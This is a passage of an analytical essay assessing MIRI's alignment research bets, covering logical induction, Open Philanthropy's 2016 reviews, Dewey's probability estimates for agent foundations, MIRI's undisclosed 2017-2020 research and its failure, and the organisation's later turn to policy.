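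The agenda has four topics under HRAD. The first is how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself. Decision theory is about how it should choose when, for example, others can predict its choice. Logical uncertainty is about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to prove or refute. Vingean reflection is about how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself. Soares and Fallenstein picked problems that they could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would be unsafe to leave to an AI. They also wrote that these problems were faced by "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", whether it arrived in ten years or in a hundred.

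### Putting a price on a theorem

The best-known result of the agenda, logical induction, is about logical uncertainty. The definition of π settles whether its 10^100th decimal digit is a 7, but nobody has computed that digit, so a sensible person would give the claim a probability of about 10%. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever B follows from A. A reasoner who obeyed it would have to know every theorem already, giving probability 1 to anything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic and probability 0 to anything they rule out.

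By early 2016 MIRI had two partial methods. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, explains that one respected logical relationships, so that two claims known to exclude each other never had probabilities adding to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of π. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a more general method that does both, and published it in September 2016.

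They imagine a stock market. For every mathematical sentence there is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price of the share. Each day a theorem prover publishes a few more theorems and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders are computer programs that look at the prices and buy or sell, and each has to be reasonably fast (it must run in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its net worth never drops below some fixed floor but can grow without limit, where one works out its net worth in every way that the still-undecided sentences could turn out. The definition is then short:

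A sequence of prices P₁, P₂, P₃, … is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

Suppose the reasoner keeps charging 20 cents for shares in "this digit of π is a 7", for one distant digit after another. A trader can sell ten of these shares for $2 and will have to pay out $1 on about one of them. By repeating this forever, the trader makes unlimited money, so a logical inductor has to bring its price down to about 10 cents, and it can do so without being told anything about π. Similarly, if two sentences exclude each other and their prices add up to $1.10, a trader who sells one share of each collects $1.10 and pays out at most $1. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many such properties from the one definition. They also give an algorithm that satisfies it. Roughly, the algorithm runs through all possible traders, gives each a limited budget, merges them into one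 trader, and looks for prices at which that trader has almost nothing to gain.

The algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. Soares had already answered a similar complaint about one of the two earlier methods, saying that existing theories of ideal reasoning couldn't be computed at all, so even a doubly exponential running time was progress. Logical induction was a clear success on the agenda's own terms, because MIRI had named a problem in 2014 and had a substantial answer to it two years later.

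Whether the answer would make AI safer is a separate question. Soares expected that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. The researchers used logic because it was the best tool they had for writing down claims like "this program outputs 7". But any general AI would have to handle questions it didn't have time to work out, and a theory of how to do this well would make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people understand.

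### The reviews of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, asked MIRI for five of its best recent results to assess whether any of this work was worth funding. Its technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, reviewed the four results that had been written up, with two advisers reading each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside Open Philanthropy also reviewed papers. The fifth result, logical induction, was the one MIRI thought most impressive. MIRI hadn't written it up yet and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it.

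Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one thought few computer scientists could have produced the paper on self-reference in a theorem prover. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, its advisers thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce the total output in one to three years.

The advisers also doubted that the work was relevant, with a strong consensus that it was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Soares quotes one reviewer of the theorem-prover paper, who wrote that "we probably don't live in a world where this particular problem is an issue". The reviewer expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped. These count as advance judgements about the conditions under which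 the agenda would be useful, because they were made before ChatGPT existed.

Before the reviews, Soares of MIRI had also given Open Philanthropy his own predictions, with only an 8% chance that the outside reviewers would think one of the papers good on its own and a 20% chance for another. Those forecasts held up well. But MIRI also said that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If that is right, bad reviews were about equally likely either way, and they are hardly evidence of whether MIRI had made progress. MIRI deserves credit for saying so in advance, since the same explanation would have looked like an excuse afterwards. But its accurate forecasts don't support the agenda, because anyone who thought the work was worthless would also have forecast bad reviews.

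Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. It added something close to a stopping rule, saying that in two or three years it was unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case that the research was valuable. A year later, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. By then MIRI was also starting new research that it would mostly keep private.

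### How Dewey got to 10%

For the 2016 review, Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) quantified the remaining disagreement but warned that some of the numbers were very likely miscalibrated.

Dewey put the probability that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI systems at about 25%. This is a dated public estimate of the agenda's applicability condition. He had looked for cases in which a complete set of axioms for some part of reasoning had helped anyone design or fix an AI system, and had found none. The closest precedents were Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction from the 1960s that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones, and AIXI is an ideal agent built on it. Neither seemed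 to have been applicable to real AI. Dewey also thought that practical approximations might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive.

Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about HRAD, and Dewey counted this as further evidence against it. Based on the two concerns together, he estimated a probability of about 20% that a mature version of HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research.

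But Dewey was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising than HRAD, especially training AI to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of, an idea that draws on Christiano's work. If that succeeded, HRAD would have little to add. Dewey therefore lowered the probability that HRAD would be very helpful to about 10%, and thought this figure should guide decisions.

The 10% is a judgement informed by the other numbers, not calculated from them. If HRAD had a 20% chance of helping and mattered only in the 25% of cases where the alternative disappointed, the answer would be 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. To reach 10% this way, HRAD would need a 40% chance of helping in those cases. That isn't absurd, since Dewey says that serious problems with learning from humans would be a reason for more optimism about HRAD. Dewey also allows that parts of HRAD might turn out to be necessary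 for making learned reasoning reliable, in which case it could help even where the alternative worked.

Dewey's 10% assumed that HRAD had already reached "a high level of maturity", so it was not the overall chance that MIRI would succeed. If MIRI had, say, a 30% chance of getting the theory that far, its overall chance of success was about 3%.

Ngo objects that Dewey was deferring to the taste of AI researchers who didn't yet take the risks of AGI seriously. This is partly fair, because Dewey did count HRAD's shortage of supporters against it, both as evidence about its quality and as a reason it would attract fewer people to the field. But Dewey says the biggest single piece of evidence on this point was the opinion of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers, who took the risks seriously enough to advise a funder on them. Dewey also considered the best argument for ignoring the lack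 of interest, which was the example of MIRI's work on decision theory. That work had won over few professional philosophers, and Dewey still thought it a significant advance. But this was mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it closely thought so, and nobody comparable had vouched for HRAD as a whole.

The 75% figure is easier to challenge. A commenter pointed out that Christiano's approach had received perhaps a tenth of the online discussion that MIRI's had, and might look better only because fewer people had looked for its faults. Christiano replied that it was also much more concrete, which made it easier to criticise, and that many of its known problems would come up in MIRI's approach too.

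### Why a 10% chance was worth some money

Dewey nevertheless wanted someone to fund HRAD, mainly because it was neglected. Other AI researchers and funders were likely to pursue the more promising alternatives anyway, whereas if HRAD turned out to matter, Open Philanthropy's money might make the difference. MIRI could also use more money immediately, while most other technical safety work needed both money and a lot of a funder's staff time.

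A second purpose was to find out more. Dewey wanted HRAD research to continue on a large enough scale that evidence about its applicability would build up, other researchers would come across the work and perhaps take it up, and the field would probably notice if it was more important than it looked. MIRI's size at the time seemed about right for this, and Dewey was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

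This is a better argument than saying that a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe is worth a lot, because it gives a reason to fund one small group and a reason to stop there. But it only works if the evidence Dewey hoped for could appear.

### The evidence Dewey hoped for

Dewey argued that if HRAD were likely to apply to advanced AI, some of its early results should apply to current AI, especially if advanced systems end up resembling current ones. Dewey thought attempts to apply them would be very informative, and named success as the most likely reason for becoming more optimistic. This is close to an advance prediction, and anyone can check it.

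Soares replied in the comments that AIXI was a poor precedent because it mostly combined ideas already in use in the field, and that the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes offered better examples of useful basic theory. Soares added that a good theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty should be useful in the way that Bayesian justifications are useful in machine learning. This reply strengthens the argument from precedent, but it also makes Dewey's test harder to avoid. Machine-learning researchers apply Bayesian arguments to the systems they have now, so if logical induction is a similar kind of theory, they should eventually find a use for it on those systems too.

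Dewey also said that much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the AI of 2017, and that he didn't know how to get much evidence about whether HRAD would apply in that case. An agenda's supporters can stay fairly confident for a long time on this basis, because failures on today's systems aren't evidence against the agenda applying to very different ones.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what happened to that part of the estimate. Suppose Dewey had given a 50% chance that early advanced AI would resemble the systems of 2017 and a 50% chance that it would be quite different. Suppose he had also given HRAD a 10% chance of applying in the first case and a 40% chance in the second. His overall estimate would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 25%, with four fifths of it coming from the second case. If developers then build advanced AI out of large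 neural networks trained on data, the first case holds and the estimate drops to 10%, although nobody has learned anything new about how well HRAD would have worked in the second.

It was hard to find out how useful HRAD would be for an unfamiliar kind of AI, but easier to tell whether one was coming. Supporters could have published their odds that deep learning would stall, and updated them as it kept advancing. Dewey wasn't sure whether MIRI disagreed about the 25%, and thought the real disagreement might be about how well the alternatives would work.

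A supporter can still reply that the AI that matters most hasn't arrived yet, and may differ from language models as much as they differ from the systems of 2017. This is possible, but it is a new forecast that needs its own date and probability, rather than a defense of a bet on a world that didn't come about.

### A hedge, or a theory of every agent

A month after Dewey's post, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna published the best-known version of the portfolio argument, *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). Krakovna arranges research groups by how similar they expect future AI to be to current AI. In Krakovna's view, researchers who expect a strong similarity should test today's systems, while those who don't should work more from first principles or look for other designs that would be safe. Krakovna wants the field to cover every reasonable assumption. She considers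 MIRI valuable, despite its controversial research, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

Krakovna doesn't say how probable an assumption has to be to count as "reasonable". A unique combination of assumptions can't be enough, because any sufficiently odd agenda has one. Dewey's 25% supplies the missing figure, so the two pieces are stronger together.

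The portfolio argument also defends MIRI's funders more than MIRI itself. As Dewey understood it, MIRI's leaders believed that advanced AI would very probably cause a catastrophe without significant progress on many HRAD problems. They didn't see their work as one hedge among several. If their belief was wrong, the portfolio argument doesn't justify it, even if funding them was sensible.

How HRAD was going to help also matters, and MIRI's supporters gave different accounts. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sorts these into four arguments, and the arrival of language models affects them very differently.

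The most modest argument for HRAD research, incidental utility, is that it teaches us something relevant to AI safety, such as how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI fail, even if it isn't the most important work in the field. The more ambitious deconfusion argument is that people have no hope of aligning advanced AI while they are confused about what agents and reasoning are, just as nobody could have sent a rocket to the Moon before the invention of calculus. Both arguments should hold for any AI, but the deconfusion argument is hard to test, because the final theory needn't be precise and people can become less confused without producing anything that others can check.

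The remaining arguments promise a precise theory. Rice and Manheim write P(x) for the statement that we can understand and predict in a satisfying way how an AI system x will act. The precise specification argument is that HRAD will lead to a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system:

∃x P(x)

Engineers could then build that system from the ground up. The prediction argument is that HRAD will lead to a theory that makes P(x) true for every advanced system, including neural networks that nobody understands from the inside:

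∀x P(x)

Of the four arguments, only precise specification depends on something that did not happen, which is that the people building AI wait for the theory and then follow it. If they build something else first, the theory may be correct but come too late. This doesn't excuse a failure of the prediction argument, because a theory that covers every agent has to cover language models to the extent that they are agents. If it predicts nothing about them, it has failed by its own standard.

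Even for precise specification, the excuse is weaker than it looks. Soares agreed with Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016 that, by default, people probably wouldn't have a principled understanding of how early smarter-than-human AI reasons. But he thought basic research could change what kind of AI would come first more easily than they expected. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, written after the reviews, likewise reports that MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning AI without new paradigms more principled than current machine learning. So MIRI hoped to help bring about the world in which the theory would be most useful. If that world doesn't arrive, part of the plan has failed, and the outcome can't be put down to bad luck alone.

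### Two defences that don't fit together

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience and has long criticised MIRI's views, has offered a version of the ex-ante defence. Cannell thought MIRI had a very small chance of success but was still a reasonable bet for at least one team to make, in case the people who believed in deep learning were all wrong. Cannell concedes that this opinion may never have appeared in public at the time, so it isn't an advance prediction. Still, Krakovna and Dewey were making similar arguments publicly in 2017, so the defence wasn't invented after the fact. The defence also fits the size of the bet, since MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year in 2016, and Garrabrant has estimated that over the decade to 2021 it had an average of about four agent foundations researchers whose work outsiders could follow.

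The other common defence is that the work never depended on how anyone built AI. Garrabrant says that people often wrongly assume MIRI believes in old-fashioned, logic-based AI because its papers are full of agents that prove theorems. In Garrabrant's account, the researchers cared about agency in general and studied those agents because they could say something definite about them. The record supports this. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein wrote about almost any sufficiently advanced AI, and in 2016 Soares wrote that building practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal".

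A supporter can't use both defences for the same failure. If HRAD was insurance against the failure of deep learning, then deep learning's success explains why HRAD hasn't been useful, but it also means HRAD did depend on how people built AI. If HRAD applied to any advanced AI, then deep learning's success doesn't explain the failure, and the results ought to be useful now. Cannell accepts both descriptions and adds that choosing such general work may have been a missed opportunity, since MIRI could have studied neural networks instead.

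One way to reconcile them is to say that HRAD might be true of every agent but worth much more in a world without deep learning, where there would be no language models to experiment on and no way to train a system on human feedback. This position is coherent and close to Dewey's reasoning about the 75%. Its supporters are still committed to the claim that the results should apply to language models, even if other methods are more useful there, and that claim can be checked.

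### What the results have been used for

In 2017 Dewey anticipated the most popular link, writing that it might be possible in theory to describe a neural network learning to predict its inputs as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that the description might not help anyone understand how such networks work or fail. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) applies this idea to language models. If engineers came to rely on the idea, that would support the general approach, but it wouldn't do much to support MIRI's work, because Solomonoff induction is fifty years older than the 2014 agenda, and Soares and Fallenstein cite it mainly to explain where it falls short.

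Supporters of agent foundations have also been cautious about this link. One argued that the field is relevant to real systems, citing evidence that language models approximate Solomonoff induction when they learn from examples in a prompt. The same supporter then called the connection very loose and promised a better example.

The comments on Ngo's 2026 essay give a similar impression. One commenter joined MIRI's circle early and came up with the main result in a paper on how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate. That commenter now doubts that agent foundations has much connection to aligning the AI that companies are developing, and calls it an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. Another listed some promising theoretical work, including early research on games with many agents and on using causal diagrams to define what an agent is, but said it wasn't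 ready for use in real AI systems. Ngo counts both lines of research as agent foundations. That may describe the subject fairly, but the 2014 agenda shouldn't get credit for the newer work unless that work grew out of the agenda's results.

Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, thinks that several of MIRI's results contain deep insights that nobody has built on yet. He reports that a logic professor considers one of them, a 2013 paper on how a system can assign probabilities to its own statements, good enough for every logic textbook. Good mathematics may go unapplied for decades, but Dewey's test was about applications to current AI. After nine years, with far more systems to try it on, the examples offered are a loose analogy and some work that isn't ready. That counts against the claim that HRAD applies to any advanced AI, but much less against Cannell's claim that it was a reasonable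 hedge.

### Failing gracefully

Whether a bet was reasonable also depends on how bad it would be to lose. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose ideas influenced MIRI's decision theory, complained in the comments on Ngo's essay that it was too kind to MIRI. Dai pointed out that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" itself, with a small team. More money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded that attempt.

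Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016, and argued that in any case the plan would fail gracefully. MIRI's first step was to solve agent foundations. If it couldn't, it would never reach the dangerous step of building anything, and if it could, it would understand the situation much better by the time it had to decide what to do. Ngo contrasts this with putting a lot of money and computing power into systems that nobody understands.

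Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, had already argued at greater length that the plan was bad on the information available at the time, even if alignment had turned out to be easy. This is the right kind of argument because it doesn't rely on hindsight, and Dai recalls opposing the plan as early as 2004. A commenter there gave much the same answer as Ngo, that you use the solution if you find one and otherwise don't build the AI. Dai replied that a small team working in secret and in a hurry can't be trusted to know whether it has solved the problem. Cryptographers have published proofs that a system was secure, let the whole research community attack them, and discovered years later that an assumption in the proof was wrong. Dai thinks MIRI might well have destroyed the world if its ideas had almost worked, so we are lucky that they fell so far short.

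Dai is right that "it failed gracefully" describes the failure that happened. MIRI didn't find the theory, so it had nothing to build. As of 2014, it could also have failed by finding a theory that looked complete and wasn't, and that failure wouldn't have been graceful. Judging the plan only by its harmless outcome would be outcome bias.

Ngo has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether Open Philanthropy should have given more in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy, the larger grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI's main work at the time was agent foundations, and some of its staff were moving towards machine learning. A funder could have paid for several years of theory and still refused to pay for building anything. Dai's evidence that MIRI meant to build AGI is that it had said so around 2013 and, as far as Dai can remember, didn't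 clearly take it back until much later. MIRI's 2013 bylaws do list creating a smarter-than-human intelligence among its purposes, but only "as necessary". Dai also cites a former MIRI researcher's statement, made after 2016, that the organisation was looking for people to join a determined attempt at building AGI.

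## MIRI's unpublished research of 2017 to 2020

In 2017, the year Dewey published his estimate of HRAD's chances, MIRI began a second line of research alongside agent foundations. It became MIRI's largest project, but by the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders had given up on it. Outsiders know roughly what the research was for and that it failed, but MIRI kept most of it private, so it's much harder to judge whether this bet was reasonable.

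MIRI introduced the project in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post under Soares's name. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, repeatedly making small adjustments to a network's internal numbers to improve its score. This works extremely well, but it produces systems whose inner workings nobody designed and few people can interpret. Soares compared gradient descent to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. An AI trained towards one target might likewise pursue another. MIRI therefore sought "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", which would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start.

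The new methods didn't have to be as fast or as easy to use as machine learning, and Soares warned that they wouldn't be sorting cat pictures soon. The staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. They also looked for parts of thinking that a program could do transparently without returning to old-fashioned, hand-written AI, and they ran experiments on some alignment problems. MIRI gave few other technical details.

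Fallenstein had started a forerunner of this work about three years earlier, when nobody knew whether it would lead anywhere. In 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped it would eventually lead to ways to work on every basic alignment problem.

A year later, MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2020) then quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts on it. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

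### A failure with three possible causes

MIRI deserves credit for making this announcement without renaming the project or claiming that a smaller result had been the goal all along. Some staff left, others moved to different experiments, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it wanted to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors. Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a losing programme as long as they were honest about its record. MIRI's leaders met that condition but mostly gave up the programme.

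But Soares's three causes have different implications. If MIRI carried out the work badly, a better team might succeed with the same ideas. If the problem was too hard, the ideas might still work with more time. Only a flaw in the theory would be a reason for everyone to drop it. In Lakatos's terms, the first two explanations place the failure in the protective belt, and the third places it in the hard core. Soares didn't choose an explanation that favored the theory, but leaving the question open still protected it. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory, and some staff stayed to try to rescue the work.

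This is Duhem's problem again, and MIRI can't be blamed for failing to solve it in a few months. Other people usually help with it, as the chemists who argued about chlorine could by checking each other's measurements, but nobody outside MIRI could check its experiments.

The decision to stop also depended on how soon AGI might arrive. Soares explained that the work was moving too slowly, given that timeline and how difficult alignment seemed, and that a field in this position is sometimes "better off giving up". This is a good reason to stop, since a project that needs another 20 years is worth continuing if AGI is 30 years away but probably not if it is 10 years away.

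However, "too slow" compares the pace of the research with the time left before AGI, and MIRI gave no figure for either. The research may have gone worse than its leaders expected in 2018, or they may have come to expect AGI sooner. The first would count against the original bet much more than the second, since the project might have been on schedule for a later deadline. MIRI later published an estimate of the time left, from a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023. The median was nine years until AGI, with one outlier at 52. Similar polls in 2018 and 2020 would have shown how much the estimates changed over that period.

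The deadline wasn't a stopping rule either, because MIRI hadn't said in advance how much progress it needed by what date. It still stopped after about three years, sooner than many stopping rules would have required.

After the project failed, MIRI's research leaders remained just as pessimistic about other people's approaches, and said that their own next directions were unlikely to resemble the popular ones. This was logically consistent, since failing to find a replacement for gradient descent doesn't make gradient descent any safer. But MIRI kept the belief that had motivated the project and made no new prediction by which anyone could test it.

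### What secrecy does to the defence

In 2018, MIRI announced a policy of making its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organization unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI's main worry was that a theory of safe optimization might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes computers more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing something like it would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which example its results would resemble. Its researchers also reported that they thought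 more freely in closed meetings, because they didn't have to work out beforehand whether an idea was dangerous. Soares doubted that anyone would gain much from reading half-finished thoughts, which he compared to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

These are respectable reasons, and MIRI was open about the drawbacks. Soares expected them to be substantial, and one he listed was that donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting. He added that he was trying to convey what he believed, not necessarily why he believed it.

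That last remark is a serious problem for the ex-ante defence. Whether a bet was reasonable depends on the reasons for it, and the most important reasons here were technical. Outsiders could follow the argument that gradient descent is dangerous, but not the argument that these particular ideas might replace it. Only the second argument made this project a better bet than any other attempt to replace gradient descent.

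The milestones were private too. Soares wrote that many people at MIRI had long-term models of "what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". If so, MIRI had something like the milestones that make a bet easy to score, and could have learned a lot from hitting or missing them. Outsiders learned only that the staff felt encouraged in 2018, had mixed feelings in 2019 and lost hope in 2020.

Even the one remaining public forecast, that the research wouldn't end soon, is hard to score. Its leaders abandoned the research as their main effort two years later, which makes the forecast seem wrong. But according to a MIRI employee, at least one team that started in 2017 was still at work in 2023.

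The one visible success has the same weakness. Soares reported in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution while working on the new directions. It solved the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda, about how an agent can trust its successors. He promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually". About a year later, a supporter of MIRI noted that it hadn't appeared, but trusted that Soares was telling the truth. Soares probably was, but the supporter was vouching for his character, and nobody could check the mathematics.

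The same supporter argued that secrecy had changed very little, because hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work when it was public, and the few who engaged with it, such as Christiano and Dai, mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed. The supporter also pointed out that MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, so its silence didn't imply it had nothing to show. The point about silence is a good one, but the claim that secrecy changed little overlooks the reviews of 2016 and Dewey's estimates, which still help us judge agent foundations today and were possible only because the work was public.

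MIRI could show donors little beyond its size. MIRI (2019) told them that it had doubled its research team in two years, which they could verify, but a bigger team is only a cost until it produces something. MIRI reported in *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) that several donors had raised concerns, including that they lacked the data to compare it with other places to give.

MIRI has grounds for keeping its failed research secret as long as it doesn't know why the project failed, and the secrecy keeps anyone else from finding out. If the theory was flawed, publishing it would do little harm and would save other people from repeating the mistake. If MIRI only carried it out badly, the ideas might still be powerful, and the original reason for hiding them would still apply. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that, for some research areas, nobody really knows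 what MIRI tried or how it failed.

By Baron and Hershey's reasoning, then, the outcome is fair evidence about this decision. MIRI may have had excellent reasons in 2017, but it chose not to share them, and it can't expect outsiders to discount the failure based on reasons they have never seen.

### A bet that MIRI expected to lose

Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, gave the fullest defence in 2021. Cannell had written that MIRI bet heavily against deep learning and lost just as heavily. Bensinger agreed that this was "straightforwardly true" in two ways. Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that neural networks would be a big deal, and had expected an approach other than neural networks or old-fashioned symbolic AI to reach milestones such as mastering Go. MIRI had also bet on inventing AI that would be easier to align, which it thought probably wouldn't work but had a high enough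 expected value to be worth trying.

Neither loss seemed very important to Bensinger. He thought it would matter if MIRI were wrong about a separate prediction, that deep learning would be too opaque to align, but he saw no sign that it was.

The distinction is fair, and it sets this case apart from the usual defense that an agenda was meant for a world that didn't come about. MIRI began its search for new foundations partly because deep learning might win, so it can't blame the search's failure on deep learning winning unexpectedly. Its leaders also gave up the search two years before ChatGPT came out. The speed of deep learning's progress may still have hurt the project by leaving it less time.

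There is also some evidence that MIRI really did expect to lose. In 2018 it wrote only that its approaches "have a shot". In an earlier public Q&A, it had put its odds of getting the first AGI designs to be easy to align at more than 1%, while admitting that the odds weren't stellar. So Bensinger wasn't inventing modest expectations after the fact. But "more than 1%" covers almost any probability, and someone who joined MIRI after reading the 2018 post, which was partly a recruitment pitch, couldn't have told whether the staff privately meant 2% or 40%.

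A low chance of success isn't a problem in itself, as the design agenda showed. The trouble is that expected value depends on the alternatives, and MIRI's estimate of those depended on the prediction about opacity. Suppose that the search for new foundations had a 3% chance of averting a catastrophe. Suppose that the same money spent on aligning deep learning had a 1% chance if deep learning is too opaque and a 5% chance if it isn't. If q is the probability that it's too opaque, the two projects are equally good when

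0.03 = 0.01q + 0.05(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.5. Someone who is 90% sure that deep learning is too opaque should put the alternative at only 1.4% and choose MIRI's project, though it fails 97 times in 100. Someone who is 20% sure should put the alternative at 4.2% and choose that instead. These numbers are invented, but any version of Bensinger's defence needs a value for q, and people in the field disagree about it enormously.

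It's also unclear what would lower MIRI's own value. Bensinger asked Cannell how things could go well if developers built the first AGI with the machine-learning methods of 2021. Cannell proposed aiming for AI about as well aligned as people are, testing it inside closed simulations, and copying whatever brain circuits produce empathy and altruism. Bensinger accepted that an AGI only as aligned as a human would remove nearly all the danger. He also thought that computer scientists could robustly align deep networks if they had enough time, but he doubted whether they could do it in the few years they would have.

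MIRI had already written in 2018 that such systems would be too opaque to align "in practice", so this wasn't a retreat. But the prediction again depends on a deadline, which makes it hard to score. Progress in understanding neural networks doesn't refute it if MIRI can answer that the progress is too slow. To make the claim testable before AGI arrives, MIRI would have had to say how much researchers would fail to understand about networks of a given size by a given year.

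### "Absolutely the right bet"

In December 2025 MIRI was running its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI 2025). In the comments, someone asked for a list of its projects and their costs, and asked which of its failures had been justifiable given what it knew at the time. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied with an ex-ante defence. He wrote that a "research push of 2020/2021" had been "absolutely the right bet", though it resulted in essentially nothing. It was an ambitious project with many people, built on a speculative idea that "had a shot at being amazing". He said this was his opinion as an employee and that he couldn't speak for Soares or Yudkowsky, so it is not MIRI's official verdict.

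It isn't certain that Sabien meant the research that began in 2017. His description fits, since that was a large project on a speculative idea and MIRI's team was at its biggest in 2020, but the dates fit less well. MIRI's leaders had already given up on it by December 2020, and MIRI's history describes 2021 and 2022 as years of looking for better plans, with smaller-scale support for the older programmes. It seems most likely that Sabien was dating the 2017 project by its last and busiest phase, but he may have meant the attempt to rescue it or one of the new experiments that followed. MIRI has published so little that readers have to guess which project its employee was defending.

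Sabien also wrote that when people at MIRI give something an X% chance of working out, "we seem to be actually pretty calibrated". Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Checking Sabien's claim requires a list of forecasts made beforehand, including forgotten ones, and Sabien didn't provide such a list.

Even with the list, checking calibration on long shots would reveal very little about whether the projects were bold bets or a waste of money. Suppose that MIRI had started twenty projects, given each a 2% chance of success, and seen all twenty fail. If 2% was right, the probability of twenty failures was 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the projects were nearly hopeless, with a 0.1% chance each, it was about 98%. The likelihood ratio is 0.67 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.68, so an outsider who started at even odds between the two figures would still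 give the 2% figure about a 41% chance of being right.

Forecasts about milestones would have been more informative, because a sensible project should reach many of its early milestones. MIRI could have published these forecasts without revealing its ideas. For example, it could have given someone it trusted a description of milestone A, announced a 60% chance of reaching it by the end of 2019, and later reported the result. A few separate milestones might also have helped distinguish between Soares's three causes. Repeated delays in finishing the software would point to poor execution, while experiments that came out wrong even though the software worked would point to the theory. MIRI could still release any dated probabilities its staff wrote down at the time, as some research funders have done with theirs.

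Sabien attributed the missing lists mainly to MIRI's wish to try strange things, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify every one exhaustively, rather than to secrecy. Some donors are happy to fund this, expecting many failures and an occasional home run, and he thought those who want something more measurable should give MIRI less. This is the portfolio argument applied inside a single organization, and it's a coherent way to spend money. But a donor who hears about the home runs and not the number of attempts can't tell whether the portfolio is any good.

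Enough donors were satisfied to make MIRI's 2025 fundraiser the most successful in its history, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Individual supporters gave $1.8 million, and matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million, short of the $6 million target. They weren't endorsing the old research, though, because by then MIRI was asking for money to do something else.

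### MIRI's turn away from technical research

After the project ended, MIRI spent about two years reconsidering its strategy, with what MIRI (2024) later called "scaled-back alignment research ambitions". At the start of 2024 it announced that public communication and policy were now its top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the organisation had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of frontier AI for a very long time. Some technical research continued, and one member of staff dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the longer run.

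MIRI's turn to campaigning against building superintelligence is some evidence that its leaders believed what they said in 2018, though not that they were right. If MIRI had been pessimistic about deep learning because this made its own unusual research look necessary, we would expect the pessimism to fade once MIRI had no such research to justify. But MIRI stayed pessimistic, and chose to campaign rather than join the many groups that work on aligning language models.

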